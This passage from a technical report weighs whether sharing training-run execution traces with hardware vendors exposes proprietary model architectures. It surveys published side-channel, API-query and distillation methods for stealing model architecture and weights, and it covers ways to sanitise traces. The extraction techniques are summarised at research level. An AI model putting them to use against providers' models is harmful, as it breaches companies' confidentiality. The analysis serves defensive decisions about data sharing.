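On an NVIDIA Titan V, the method recovered the exact sequence of operators for 40 of 64 test networks. The average error over all 64 was 11.8%, which means the other 24 averaged about 31%. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the method's accuracy on a given network.

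The classifier recognised convolutions with an F1 score of 99.4%, but scored only 58.8% on the sigmoid activation function. Activation functions finish quickly, and the sensor took just 47,000 readings a second. The researchers report estimating the convolutional layers' settings with 96% to 97% accuracy. They knew the input size and had trained on the same type of GPU. The method did worse on some GPUs missing from the training data.

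### Caches, shared GPUs and unencrypted traffic

An attacker who can run a program on the same machine as the model may not need physical access. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) detected calls to the matrix-multiplication routine through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. The number of calls and the dimensions of the matrices depend on the architecture. For VGG, this information reduced the possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16.

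Narrowing the set that far takes at least 112 yes-or-no answers, since 10³⁵ ÷ 16 is about 2¹¹². Picking one model from a list of 60 takes only six. However, the starting set contained only VGG networks, and *Cache Telepathy* requires knowing the target's architecture family in advance, according to *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021).

Hong and colleagues used the cache to detect calls to important functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow. They also applied a similar technique to networks designed by a search program, which is a closer test of recovering a new architecture. *Ownership Verification* calls these attacks very coarse because they could detect a convolution but not its type or settings. That paper has some reason to stress the limits of earlier work, because it presents a rival method. Its method extends *Cache Telepathy* to networks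 designed by a search program, without knowing the network's family.

Leaky DNN (2020) applied the idea to a GPU shared by two users. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attacker inferred the types of layers and their order from delays caused by the GPU switching between programs. That attack goes further than Kim and colleagues' more recent one on a shared GPU, which only chose among known models.

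Hermes was more serious because it recovered weights as well as architecture. It captured the unencrypted traffic that carries a model's weights from the computer to the GPU. The paper's title, as listed in the references of *DeepTheft* (2023), describes stealing models with "lossless inference accuracy". That is plausible, because an attacker who can read the weights directly doesn't have to estimate them. Encrypting the traffic's contents would stop Hermes but not DeepSniffer, the attack by Hu and colleagues, which used only addresses.

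### Models inside a protected enclave

Intel's SGX technology lets a program run in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. A company could use one to run its model on a machine it doesn't trust. In *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), Park, Kong and colleagues reconstructed the architectures of models running inside these enclaves. Their attacker controls the operating system and can interrupt the enclave after almost every instruction, which lets the attacker measure how long each one takes.

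Some earlier attacks would fail here. One way of monitoring the cache requires the attacker and victim to share memory, which an enclave does not allow. *DeepTheft* inferred architectures from the processor's power readings, and Intel has since made those readings less precise on machines that use SGX.

A single instruction's duration reveals very little, but a long series of durations forms patterns. Park and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which function in the machine-learning library each instruction belonged to. Different kinds of layer call different functions, so the sequence of functions identifies the layers. They then counted how many times the program repeated certain loops. If a loop runs once for each output of a layer, for example, the number of repetitions gives the number of outputs.

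They tested the method on 100 randomly generated networks in each of three libraries:

| Library | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy for one network |
|---|---|---|
| Darknet | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| TensorFlow Lite | 96.4% | 68.2% |
| ONNX Runtime | 93.6% | 65.5% |

These figures are the share of each network's components that the method got right, not the share of networks it reconstructed perfectly. It always found the correct number of layers. It had the most trouble with the settings of max-pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping the largest value in each small area. It got the size of that area right only 71% of the time in Darknet, 58% in TensorFlow Lite and 72% in ONNX Runtime.

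The random test networks followed the same 24 basic patterns as the training networks, which probably made them easier to recover. Two older published networks, LeNet and VGG-7, followed none of the patterns, but the method still identified every layer type in both. It got some settings wrong in one convolution and one max-pooling layer of LeNet, and its only error on VGG-7 was one activation function.

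Other conditions also helped the attacker. The enclave ran on one desktop processor with a reserved core and a fixed clock speed. Park and colleagues averaged 50 recordings of each Darknet target, assumed they knew the input image's size, and knew the exact version of the library. An attacker targeting a different version would have to repeat part of the analysis by hand.

The other attacks from 2025 and 2026 described so far add less to reconstruction. The GPU attacks in the previous section selected from lists of candidates. NeuroDeX recovered whole networks, but from their compiled programs. The July 2026 survey still used Leaky DNN, published six years earlier, as its main example of reconstructing a model by observing how a GPU switches between programs.

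### New arrangements and new kinds of layer

An architecture can be new because it arranges familiar layers differently or because it contains a kind of layer that nobody outside the company has seen. The experiments above test the first case. Hu and colleagues' classifier selected from seven kinds of layer, and Park and colleagues generated their Darknet networks from ten.

In *SoK*, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks that use power, electromagnetic radiation or timing, and found that all the methods for recovering architectures assumed common designs. Most considered only four activation functions, and all assumed that convolution filters were square. These assumptions are usually correct and make the search much smaller, but they can lead an observer to mistake an unusual network for an ordinary one.

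Horváth and colleagues tested this with two filters, one 1 × 4 and the other 2 × 2. Both have four weights, and their electromagnetic signals looked so similar that an observer who expected square filters could easily mistake the first for the second. Their timing differed slightly, though, so an observer who had measured both shapes beforehand could probably tell them apart.

An observer can't use that solution on a secret kind of layer, because they have no examples to measure. The review warns that attacks may fail in this case. A full execution trace would be more useful, since it would at least show the new operator's name, size and place in the network.

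### When physical measurements reach the weights

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered the architectures and weights of very small networks by measuring electromagnetic radiation from the chips running them. The largest network had three hidden layers, with 6, 5 and 5 neurons. The chips were simple microcontrollers that performed the calculations one after another, so the researchers could count the neurons by looking at the signal.

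"CSI NN" identified activation functions by their timing. On one chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average and softmax about 814. Sigmoid and tanh had nearly equal averages, 189 and 185 microseconds, but their times varied differently with the input.

The weights were recoverable because the radiation also depended on the numbers the chip was processing. If an attacker knows the input to a multiplication, each possible weight implies a different result and therefore a slightly different signal. Over many measurements, the signal predicted from the correct weight should match the measured signal best. Batina and colleagues recovered weights to a precision of about 0.01.

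A GPU is a harder target because it performs many calculations at once. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used the same principle on two NVIDIA Jetsons, small computers for products such as cameras and robots. They assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture. On the older Jetson, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image network with about 5.3 million parameters. On the newer one, they recovered 316 from one layer.

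The measurements on the older device took ten days, and the calculations took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, one machine would need roughly 60 years to recover all of EfficientNet-B0 and more than 90,000 years for Llama 3 8B. An attacker could divide the work among many machines. *BarraCUDA* says that extracting all of EfficientNet-B0 was beyond the team's computing resources, but not beyond those of a well-funded company or government.

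Small errors in the weights could also ruin the copy. Horváth and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to the weights of trained image networks. MobileNet stayed above 77.8% accuracy only if its weights had a correlation of at least 0.9994 with the originals. According to the review, the best extraction accuracy at the time was 99.75%, which would not have been enough. Other networks tolerated more noise, but the number of layers alone did not predict which ones.

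For every weight-recovery method in the review, the attacker must first know or extract the architecture. A trace could therefore help someone who also has physical access to a device that runs the model, even though the trace contains no weights. The attacker would still have to make the measurements and recover the weights, which for a large model is far more work than finding the architecture.

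### How these records compare with a shared trace

Two of the studies describe physical spying but are closer to tests of what a shared trace reveals. Hu and colleagues used NVIDIA's profiler, rather than probes attached to the GPU's memory connections, to produce the information they expected probes to provide. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about what someone could learn from a profiler's output than about physical spying, where the data might be noisier.

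Maia and colleagues measured a magnetic signal, but they labeled their training data with the profilers in PyTorch and TensorFlow. In effect, they trained their classifier to predict a profiler's list of operations from the signal. A company that shares such a list gives the recipient the information that the classifier was trained to predict.

The following table compares the results of these attacks with a full execution trace.

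| | Side-channel attack | Full execution trace |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and their order | Estimates, with errors of 1.7% to 13.2% in Hu and colleagues' tests on published networks | Operator names and sequence |
| Connections | Guesses based on memory addresses | Tensor identifiers |
| Sizes | Estimates, sometimes with several possible answers | Exact shapes |
| An unfamiliar kind of layer | Possible confusion with a familiar one | Name and sizes, perhaps without the formula |
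| Weights | Successful recovery from tiny networks or a few layers, or from unencrypted traffic | None in an ordinary trace |

The recipient's advantage over side-channel attackers shrinks if the sender removes names and shapes. The recipient would then have to estimate some of the missing information, as these attackers do, and could use the same methods to check that the pieces fit together. They would still have cleaner data than most attackers. Hu and colleagues found that adding 30% random noise to their memory measurements raised the average error from 8% to 16%. The numbers left in a shared trace would not normally contain such noise unless the sender added it.

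The recipient of a trace also doesn't have to be near the hardware. But the company chooses who receives the trace and can make them sign a confidentiality agreement, which it can't do with someone who secretly measures its GPU.

### Language models on many GPUs

None of the reconstruction attacks in this section involved a language model split across many GPUs. According to Horváth and colleagues, by 2024 research on physical side channels had covered only simple fully connected networks, convolutional networks and networks with one-bit weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues measured transformers in 2025, but like Nazaraliyev and colleagues, they only distinguished among known models.

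Repeated layers might make a transformer easier to reconstruct. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with the same structure, so an observer who misread one could correct the mistake by looking at the others. But the methods that worked on image networks would need changes. Hu and colleagues based their size estimates on separate ReLU kernels, whereas a modern compiler may combine an activation function with other operations. With tensor parallelism, an observer would also need to know how many GPUs shared each layer.

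The size of the GPU could be another obstacle. The older Jetson in *BarraCUDA* has one multiprocessor (a group of processing units), the newer one has eight, and data-centre GPUs have many more. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker could place several probes over a large chip, at greater cost, but they did not test this.

For models of this size, the traces provide better evidence than the side-channel studies. The operator counts from a run on 32 GPUs were enough to work out GPT-3's depth, with no physical measurements and no classifier. A company deciding whether to share a trace of a large language model therefore can't assume it is safe just because these attacks used small networks.

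## What can a thief do with an architecture but no weights?

A thief who has worked out a model's architecture can train new weights from scratch, train weights to imitate the original model's answers, or get hold of the original weights.

| Route | What the thief still needs | What the architecture contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Text, a training recipe and computing power | Fewer design experiments |
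| Imitate the answers | Access to the model and, usually, another trained model to start from | Very little |
| Obtain the weights | A break-in, a leak or physical measurements | Instructions for running them |

### Training new weights

Computing power is the easiest of these needs to put a price on. Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For Llama 3 8B and 15 trillion tokens, that makes:

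6 × 8.03 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

An NVIDIA H100 performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in a large training run, so training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take about 500,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, this would cost $1 million to $1.5 million. The same calculation for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 gives 25 million GPU-hours and $50 million to $75 million. Both estimates are probably too low, since Meta's model card lists 1.3 million GPU-hours for the 8B model. Both models also date from 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 have presumably cost far more.

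The training budget would pay for one successful run if the thief already had the data and the recipe, but a trace lacks most of that information. A thief who trained on different data would get a different model with the same architecture, which might be better than the original or much worse. Anyone who can afford the run could use a published architecture for free, so an architecture is worth stealing only if it beats the public ones.

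### Obtaining the original weights

A thief who had also stolen the weights file would have little need for a trace. Such files normally list the name and shape of every matrix, which gives the thief most of the dimensions. A trace would add the order of the operations, the connections and the activation functions. That could save a lot of guesswork if the design is unusual, but a thief who recognised an ordinary transformer could probably get it running without the trace.

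An attacker with physical access but without the weights file might try to measure the weights. The architecture is more useful here, because the physical methods in the previous section need it to start. But none of those methods has recovered the weights of a large language model.

### Three standards for a copy

Someone who copies a model by querying it can aim to match its accuracy on some kind of task or, more strictly, to reproduce its answers, including the wrong ones. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) calls the second goal fidelity. If a model and its copy each get 80 of 100 questions right, they have the same accuracy, but they agree on only 60 questions if their mistakes all fall on different ones.

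The strictest form of fidelity is exact equivalence, in which the copy gives the same output for every input. This doesn't require identical weights. For example, two neurons in a layer can swap places and keep their connections without changing the outputs.

Exact recovery of weights has worked only on small networks. Most of the methods that Carlini and colleagues review exploit the ReLU activation function. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and an attacker can work out the weights of individual neurons from the borders between them. Production language models use other activation functions, contain attention and normalisation, and are orders of magnitude larger. They also accept only tokens, which rules out the tiny input changes that these methods rely on, and they return outputs with limited precision.

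Exact-recovery methods also usually start from a known architecture. Finding the architecture through queries is slow. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that needed 40 GPU-days for a simple seven-layer network, even though the searchers already knew the number and types of layers. A trace would remove the need for that search, but a language model's size and the limits on its inputs and outputs would still be obstacles to exact recovery.

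For most commercial purposes, matching accuracy is enough, and imitation can provide that without any knowledge of the architecture.

### Imitation on a large scale

Imitating a stronger model by training another on its outputs is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In 2026, US companies and agencies accused Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission.

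Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter cited more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later figure for Alibaba of over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would probably count some exchanges twice.

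The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They named six companies and said the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and they say it significantly shortens development and cuts training costs.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the imitators gained, and the Claude figures come from the company that considers itself the victim. The agencies describe billions of tokens, but Meta trained Llama 3 8B on more than 15 trillion, so the imitators can hardly have replaced ordinary training text with other models' answers. More likely, they used the answers to improve models that could already write well. A modest amount of good data can greatly improve a model at that stage, as Meta found when it finished Llama 3's training with high-quality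 mathematics and code.

These campaigns are strong evidence that a competitor can pursue a model's abilities without its architecture. The imitating model learns from text, so its developer can give it any structure. For instance, the agencies say DeepSeek used distillation to train V3, and V3 uses DeepSeek's own compressed form of attention. Withholding a trace from a hardware maker would not have stopped any of these campaigns, so a company worried about imitation should first look at who is querying its model.

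### What queries reveal about an architecture

A thief can also learn some of the facts in a trace by querying the model. Carlini and colleagues used the public API (the interface customers' programs use to send queries) to recover the width of several OpenAI models and the last layer of some of them.

Their method relies on the final step of a language model, which turns a list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

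scores = W · x

The list x is as long as the model is wide, and W is the output matrix. If a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, each response is a list of five scores, and each list is a mixture of the same two columns of W. Once an observer has two independent responses, every later one is a combination of them. In a model with a width of 4,096, this happens after 4,096 independent responses. The observer can therefore find the width by counting the independent responses.

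Rounding errors make the count unreliable, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to rank the independent directions in the data by strength. The strengths drop sharply after the last real direction. For five of six open models, the method found the width to within one dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

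Commercial APIs did not return the full list of scores, but OpenAI's API let users see the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and adjust the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two features to work out the remaining scores. OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed the widths.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
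|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

A thief can recover the output matrix W only up to multiplication by an invertible square matrix G. Multiplying x by the inverse of G cancels the change and leaves the scores the same, so more queries can't resolve the difference. The thief would also be missing most of the model, since the output matrix in Llama 3 8B has 525,336,576 weights, only about 6.5% of the total.

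A trace, by contrast, immediately shows the width and vocabulary size, along with the structure of every layer below the last, but none of the values in the matrix.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness independently and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their measurements of gpt-3.5-turbo suggested a width of 4,600 to 4,650. Their guess, which is plausible but unconfirmed, was that the true width was 4,096, a power of two, and that faulty responses had raised the estimate.

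They also found that the set of a model's possible outputs works as a signature. In their tests on a small open model, this signature distinguished one saved version from the versions immediately before and after it in training. A trace can't do this, because the versions run the same operators.

### The providers' response and later methods

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal only the probability of the token the model produces, and no longer let users adjust scores.

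Ellis and colleagues tested how much an outsider could still learn under those restrictions. Their method, NightVision, estimates the width from the probabilities of single tokens. It then estimates the depth from how long the model takes to respond to long inputs, using this approximation:

time ≈ β × layers × length² × width + α

The constants α and β come from timing open models whose dimensions are known. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average errors in depth and parameter count were about 53%. With an error of that size, Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, would be estimated to have 15 or 49.

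The method is also expensive. It typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative $1 per million tokens. Even about 800 billion tokens were not enough to find Llama 3.1 8B's width of 4,096. The researchers ran all the models themselves, so timings from a busy commercial service might give worse results.

Carlini and colleagues showed that if an API hides the probabilities but still allows score adjustments, an observer can recover the differences between scores from the chosen tokens alone, though this takes more queries. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the scores themselves by using rounding. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic an observer cannot learn that constant. But computers round their results, and the rounding depends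 on the size of the scores. In a separate test that also used only the chosen tokens, Chen and Gong recovered a small model's whole output layer, with the usual ambiguity.

None of these methods recovers the weights below the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that queries may not provide enough information to recover them. In one toy example, Khilar added two neurons to a 32-neuron layer. The model's answers stayed the same because the two neurons received the same input and cancelled each other's output. In another, 87.5% of the weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never exercised them.

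Toy models are weak evidence about how much of a real model is hidden in this way. But the example with the extra neurons shows that even perfect knowledge of a model's answers can be insufficient to determine its architecture. A trace would reveal the extra neurons, since it would list a matrix with 34 rows or columns instead of 32.

### Does the right architecture improve a copy?

In one test of whether knowing an architecture helps an imitator, Chaudhuri and colleagues built substitutes for a small translation model, using the numbers of layers and attention heads they had inferred from power and temperature readings. They did not know the width of the feed-forward layers, so they tried 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The substitutes' BERT scores, which measure how close two texts are in meaning, were 93.5, 93.08 and 93.53.

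The paper concludes that even a partial leak allows someone to build a close substitute. The experiment does not show that the leak was necessary, because it included no substitute with the wrong number of layers or heads for comparison, and two good translations of a sentence will mean nearly the same thing whatever models produced them. The one detail the experiment did vary made almost no difference, which suggests that an imitator could get some dimensions wrong and still build a close substitute.

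### Does it help someone attack the original?

The evidence is better for adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input so that a model misclassifies it. An attacker who can't see inside the target can design the changes on a substitute model and hope they also fool the target. Hu and colleagues tested this on ResNet18, an image classifier, using 1,000 pictures from ten categories and a group of four substitutes for each attack. They counted an attack as successful only if ResNet18 put the picture in the specific wrong category they had chosen.

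| Substitute models | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Mixture of four families | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other ResNets | 43% |
| Versions of ResNet18 reconstructed from memory traffic | 75.9% |

The reconstruction had a few mistakes and left some dimensions undetermined, yet it raised the attack's success rate from 43% to 75.9%. Knowing only the model's family also helped, so a company that lets someone identify it may make this kind of attack easier. The main limitation is that Hu and colleagues attacked a single, fairly small network.

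Chaudhuri and colleagues report even higher success rates against two of Google's image transformers, ranging from 83.38% to 98.63% and averaging about 94%. They didn't compare these with results from substitutes of a different architecture, so it is unclear how much the architecture contributed. Neither study attacked a large language model, where an adversarial input would be text and the results might be quite different.

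### What a design is worth

OpenAI and Google have treated architecture as worth hiding. Carlini and colleagues quote OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the company withheld the model's size and architecture because of competition and safety, and a Google paper on PaLM 2 that left out the same details. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models but let them publish the widths of older models it had retired, which suggests that such facts lose their value quickly.

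Finlayson and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that knowing a model's width does not help a competitor improve its own model, and that customers benefit from being able to check what they are using. Their argument is persuasive when only the width is revealed, but a full trace reveals far more.

The public designs of Llama 3, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 are better evidence that architecture is not most of a model's value. Any competent team can write a program with the same structure, but it would still face the whole cost of training to get an equally good model. However, companies choose which designs to publish, so the published ones may be a poor guide to the value of those they keep secret.

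An efficiency method could be worth a lot to a rival even without the weights. DeepSeek's compressed attention, for example, reduces how much data a model stores while it writes an answer. A model keeps keys and values for all the earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. With 128 heads of 128 numbers each, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576, of which 512 are the compressed keys and values and 64 encode position. That is about 57 times fewer, and less than a third of the 2,048 that Llama 3 8B stores with grouped-query attention.

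A rival that had seen those shapes in a trace before DeepSeek published the method could have tried it in its own model. It would still have had to train that model and work out any details missing from the trace, and it would not have known which alternatives DeepSeek had rejected. But seeing the design in a large training run would have been a strong hint that it worked. For a company that spends $1 billion a year answering queries, a design that cuts that cost by 5% saves $50 million a year, about as much as the low estimate for training the largest Llama 3.

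Some of what a trace reveals, such as the number formats and how work is divided among GPUs, would help even a rival with a completely different architecture.

Traces usually go to hardware makers, not directly to competing AI companies. But a hardware maker could pass the information on, since hardware makers often serve several AI companies, or use it itself, since some, including NVIDIA, train language models. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may discourage both, but a sender who removes the sensitive fields first has less need to rely on them.

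## What can be removed from a trace before it is shared, and what use is lost?

Each use of a trace needs only some of its fields, so a sender can delete much of it, depending on what the recipient plans to do. Replay needs every operator's definition, shapes, number types and other arguments, but Liang and colleagues' replay method doesn't use the recorded times. A compute simulator needs the sizes or times of the operators and the dependencies between operators. A network simulator needs the messages, their order, the time gaps between them and the GPUs that exchange them.

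### From light edits to bare totals

The table lists the edits roughly from mildest to most severe. Each row assumes the sender makes only that edit to a full trace.

| Edit | What it hides | What the recipient can still work out | What the trace is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop call stacks, module names and scalar arguments | Code names, file names, settings such as the learning rate | Almost the whole architecture | Compute and network simulation; replay if the recipient can fill in the arguments |
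| Replace operator names with broad classes | Activation functions, the purpose of custom operators | Depth, sizes and connections | Compute and network simulation; replay with stand-in operators |
| Renumber identifiers | Matches with other traces of the same model | The whole architecture | Every use, if the new numbers are consistent |
| Round or rescale shapes and times | Exact dimensions | Ratios, and often the dimensions too | Rough simulation; replay if the new shapes fit together |
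| Merge operators into blocks | The structure inside each block | The number of blocks and how they connect | Network simulation, coarse compute simulation |
| Keep only communication | The inside of each layer | Often the depth and width | Network simulation, replay of communication |
| Keep one layer or a short excerpt | Everything outside the excerpt | The full design of what remains | Tests and replay of that part |
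| Keep only totals | Order and connections | The depth of a standard transformer, or which known model ran | Rough comparisons |

Deleting scalar arguments can break replay, because PyTorch can't run a convolution without its stride. It is safer to keep the arguments that affect speed and overwrite the others with arbitrary values. A false learning rate, for example, doesn't change how long the weight update takes.

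Replacing specific operator names with broad classes makes a trace only slightly less useful for simulation. Most activation functions read and write the same amount of data, so they take similar times on a GPU, and a simulator can treat SiLU and ReLU alike. Replacing a custom operator's name also takes little away from replay, because the recipient would need the sender's code to run that operator even with the full trace.

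Renumbering gives little protection, because the graph keeps its shape. A sender could also give each weight matrix a new identifier every time the model uses it. The recipient could then no longer use the weights to tell a repeated microbatch from a new layer. But replay would treat each use as a separate matrix. For Llama 3 8B with 16 microbatches, the copies of the layers' weights would take about 223 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The replay tool that Sridharan and colleagues describe can create tensors only when it needs them, which would avoid filling the memory but adds delays.

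Researchers have studied merging in more detail for provenance graphs, which record the steps and data that led to a result. Like a Chakra trace, a provenance graph is directed and has no loops. Cheney and Perera (2014), in *An Analytical Survey of Provenance Sanitization*, explain that merging nodes keeps every dependency between the blocks but can also create false ones. In a training trace, false dependencies can distort the timing. Suppose four layers each take 10 milliseconds in the backward pass, and combining each layer's gradients over the network takes another 10. The GPUs can send one layer's gradients while they compute the next layer's, so the whole process takes 50 milliseconds. If the sender merges the four layers into one block, no gradients can leave until the block finishes, and a simulator would predict 80 milliseconds.

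A badly chosen block can also create a loop, which the Chakra format forbids. In Llama, a sender might merge the normalisation before attention with the addition after attention, but leave attention itself out of the block. The block would then have to run both before and after attention. ProvAbs, one of the systems in the survey, prevents this by enlarging a block until no path leaves it and comes back. In this example, the block would have to include all of attention.

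Whether a company can safely share a trace of just one layer depends on what it wants to hide. The layers of a standard transformer repeat, so one layer reveals most of the design but not the number of layers. Sharing one layer therefore suits a company that wants to hide its model's size, but it is a poor choice for a company that has invented a new kind of layer. That company could instead share everything except the new layer. Liang and colleagues suggest replacing protected blocks with public ones that perform the same, though they had not built this.

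### A vendor who tests only network switches

Suppose a company trains a model across several servers and wants a switch maker to test its switches on the traffic between servers. The switch maker doesn't need the computation, so the company can replace each stretch of computation in the trace with a gap of the same length. According to Sridharan and colleagues, the MLPerf Storage benchmark similarly replaces all computation and communication with a fixed delay and replays only the storage operations.

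The company can also delete most of the communication. In the Mixtral run that Sridharan and colleagues analysed, the fast links inside each server carried mainly tensor-parallel traffic, while most of the expert traffic went over the network between servers. If the company's system works the same way, the switches never handle the tensor-parallel collectives. The company can then remove those collectives and lengthen the gaps to match, and the vendor loses nothing. This also removes one of the counts that someone could use to work out the model's depth.

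The all-to-all steps have to stay in the trace, and their number could still reveal how many layers have experts. Sharing only a short excerpt would hide that number. In the switch test that exposed the congestion problem, Sridharan and colleagues report results for ten all-reduces and ten all-to-alls, so a vendor may not need a full training step to find such a fault. The excerpt has to preserve how the two kinds of collective overlap, since each ran well alone.

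Message sizes are harder to hide. If a GPU sends 8,192 tokens to two experts each, and each token is 4,096 numbers wide at two bytes per number, the GPU sends 134,217,728 bytes in an all-to-all. Rounding this to 130 million changes the load by 3%, which hardly affects the test. But a vendor who knew the number of tokens and the number of experts per token could narrow the width to between about 3,815 and 4,120. Only three multiples of 128 lie in that range, and 4,096 is the obvious guess. Withholding the number of tokens would protect the width better, because the same message could then come from twice as many tokens at half the width.

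The gaps matter because without them the switches would seem to face a constant load. In a simulated Llama 2 job on 256 GPUs, Sridharan and colleagues found that the network links spent long periods underused while the GPUs computed or waited. The vendor can roughly estimate from the gaps how much computing the model does, but can't tell which operators it runs.

Replay loses some accuracy even with the gaps. When Sridharan and colleagues replayed only the communication of a 43-billion-parameter model, nine of the ten largest transfers achieved 1% to 29% more bandwidth than in the real run, and the tenth achieved 22% less. They attribute the faster transfers to the absence of computation competing for memory. A switch maker could probably accept errors of this size when looking for congestion, but shouldn't use the replay to promise a particular training speed.

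### Why editing one field is not enough

Shapes, message sizes, operation counts and times are all different measurements of the same model, so an unedited field can expose a change in another. Suppose a sender tries to disguise Llama 3 8B by writing 2,048 for the width of 4,096 in every shape. In a run with 8,192 tokens, a full message between GPUs still contains 33,554,432 numbers, and dividing by the number of tokens gives 4,096. If the sender corrects the message sizes as well, the operation count for the attention output matrix still gives the answer:

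√(274,877,906,944 ÷ (2 × 8,192)) = 4,096

The sender could correct that too, but the durations would still be wrong. A matrix half as wide and half as tall needs a quarter of the arithmetic, so the recorded time would be about four times too long. In *Predictive Performance Modeling and Synthetic Workload Generation*, Constantin and Mihailescu (2026) timed 32 kinds of operation ten times each on the same GPU and report errors of 3.01% to 9.14%, far too small to explain a fourfold difference. They could not yet accurately predict the time for a size they had not measured, but a recipient with the same GPU could time the suspected sizes.

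If the sender also corrects the durations, the result is a consistent trace of a smaller model. The vendor can simulate it, but would then be tuning hardware for a model the company doesn't run.

Rounding causes similar trouble. Rounded to the nearest thousand, Llama's 28,672 becomes 29,000 and its 14,336 becomes 14,000. The gate halves the first number to 14,500, but the next matrix accepts only 14,000, so a replay would stop with an error. The sender can avoid this by rounding the basic dimensions first and deriving the others from them. But GPU kernels usually process matrices in tiles, often 64 or 128 numbers wide, and a rounded width such as 4,000 is a multiple of neither. The replay might therefore use different kernels and run at a misleading speed.

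### What Google hid in its cluster trace

In November 2011, Google published 29 days of records from a cluster of about 11,000 computers, showing which jobs ran and what resources they used. Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein (2012) describe how they prepared the data in *Obfuscatory obscanturism*. They mainly wanted to protect commercial information, such as the size of Google's fleet, its hardware and any unannounced products.

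They replaced job and user names with keyed hashes, codes that are always the same for the same name but can't be recomputed without the secret key. Each type of field had its own key, so outsiders could not match values between fields. They replaced software versions with their rank, so versions 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0 became 1, 2 and 3. Researchers could still see that a job needed a newer version, but not which one. They divided processor and memory values by the largest machine's capacity and limited their precision. They did not alter times or the number of processor cycles per instruction, which they thought would be useless if altered.

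Reiss and colleagues expected the rescaling to fail for processor use. Many programs keep exactly one processor core busy, so a chart of all the measurements has a spike at one core. Anyone who finds the spike knows the scale and can convert every other value back. The spike was still visible when the researchers rounded the measurements to a fifth of a core.

Rescaled tensor shapes have the same weakness. If a sender divides all of Llama's dimensions by 28,672, the width becomes 0.143 and the size of an attention head becomes 0.00446. Heads of 128 numbers are common, so a recipient could guess that 0.00446 stands for 128 and recover every other dimension.

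A recipient can sometimes undo a more complicated distortion by using sums. If the trace contains the distorted values of two or more quantities and of their total, the recipient has an equation that the distortion must satisfy, and enough of these equations reveal it. Machine-learning traces contain many such sums. In Llama, for instance, the query, key and value widths of 4,096, 1,024 and 1,024 add up to the 6,144 columns of the combined matrix.

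Reiss and colleagues also warn that a recipient can remove random noise by averaging measurements that should be alike. This is easy with a transformer because its layers repeat. If a sender adds independent noise of 20% to the time of each layer, averaging over 32 layers leaves an error of about 3.5%. Averaging over 16 microbatches as well leaves about 0.9%. The sender could prevent this by using the same random error for every copy of a value, but that is another distortion that sums could expose.

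Google addressed its most difficult commercial concerns by choosing what to publish. It released data from only one cluster so that nobody could calculate the size of the fleet, and it picked an older cluster without unusual hardware or a dominant sensitive service. An AI company could likewise share a trace of an older model. That would protect its current design, but hardware makers want traces to prepare for future workloads, which an old model represents poorly.

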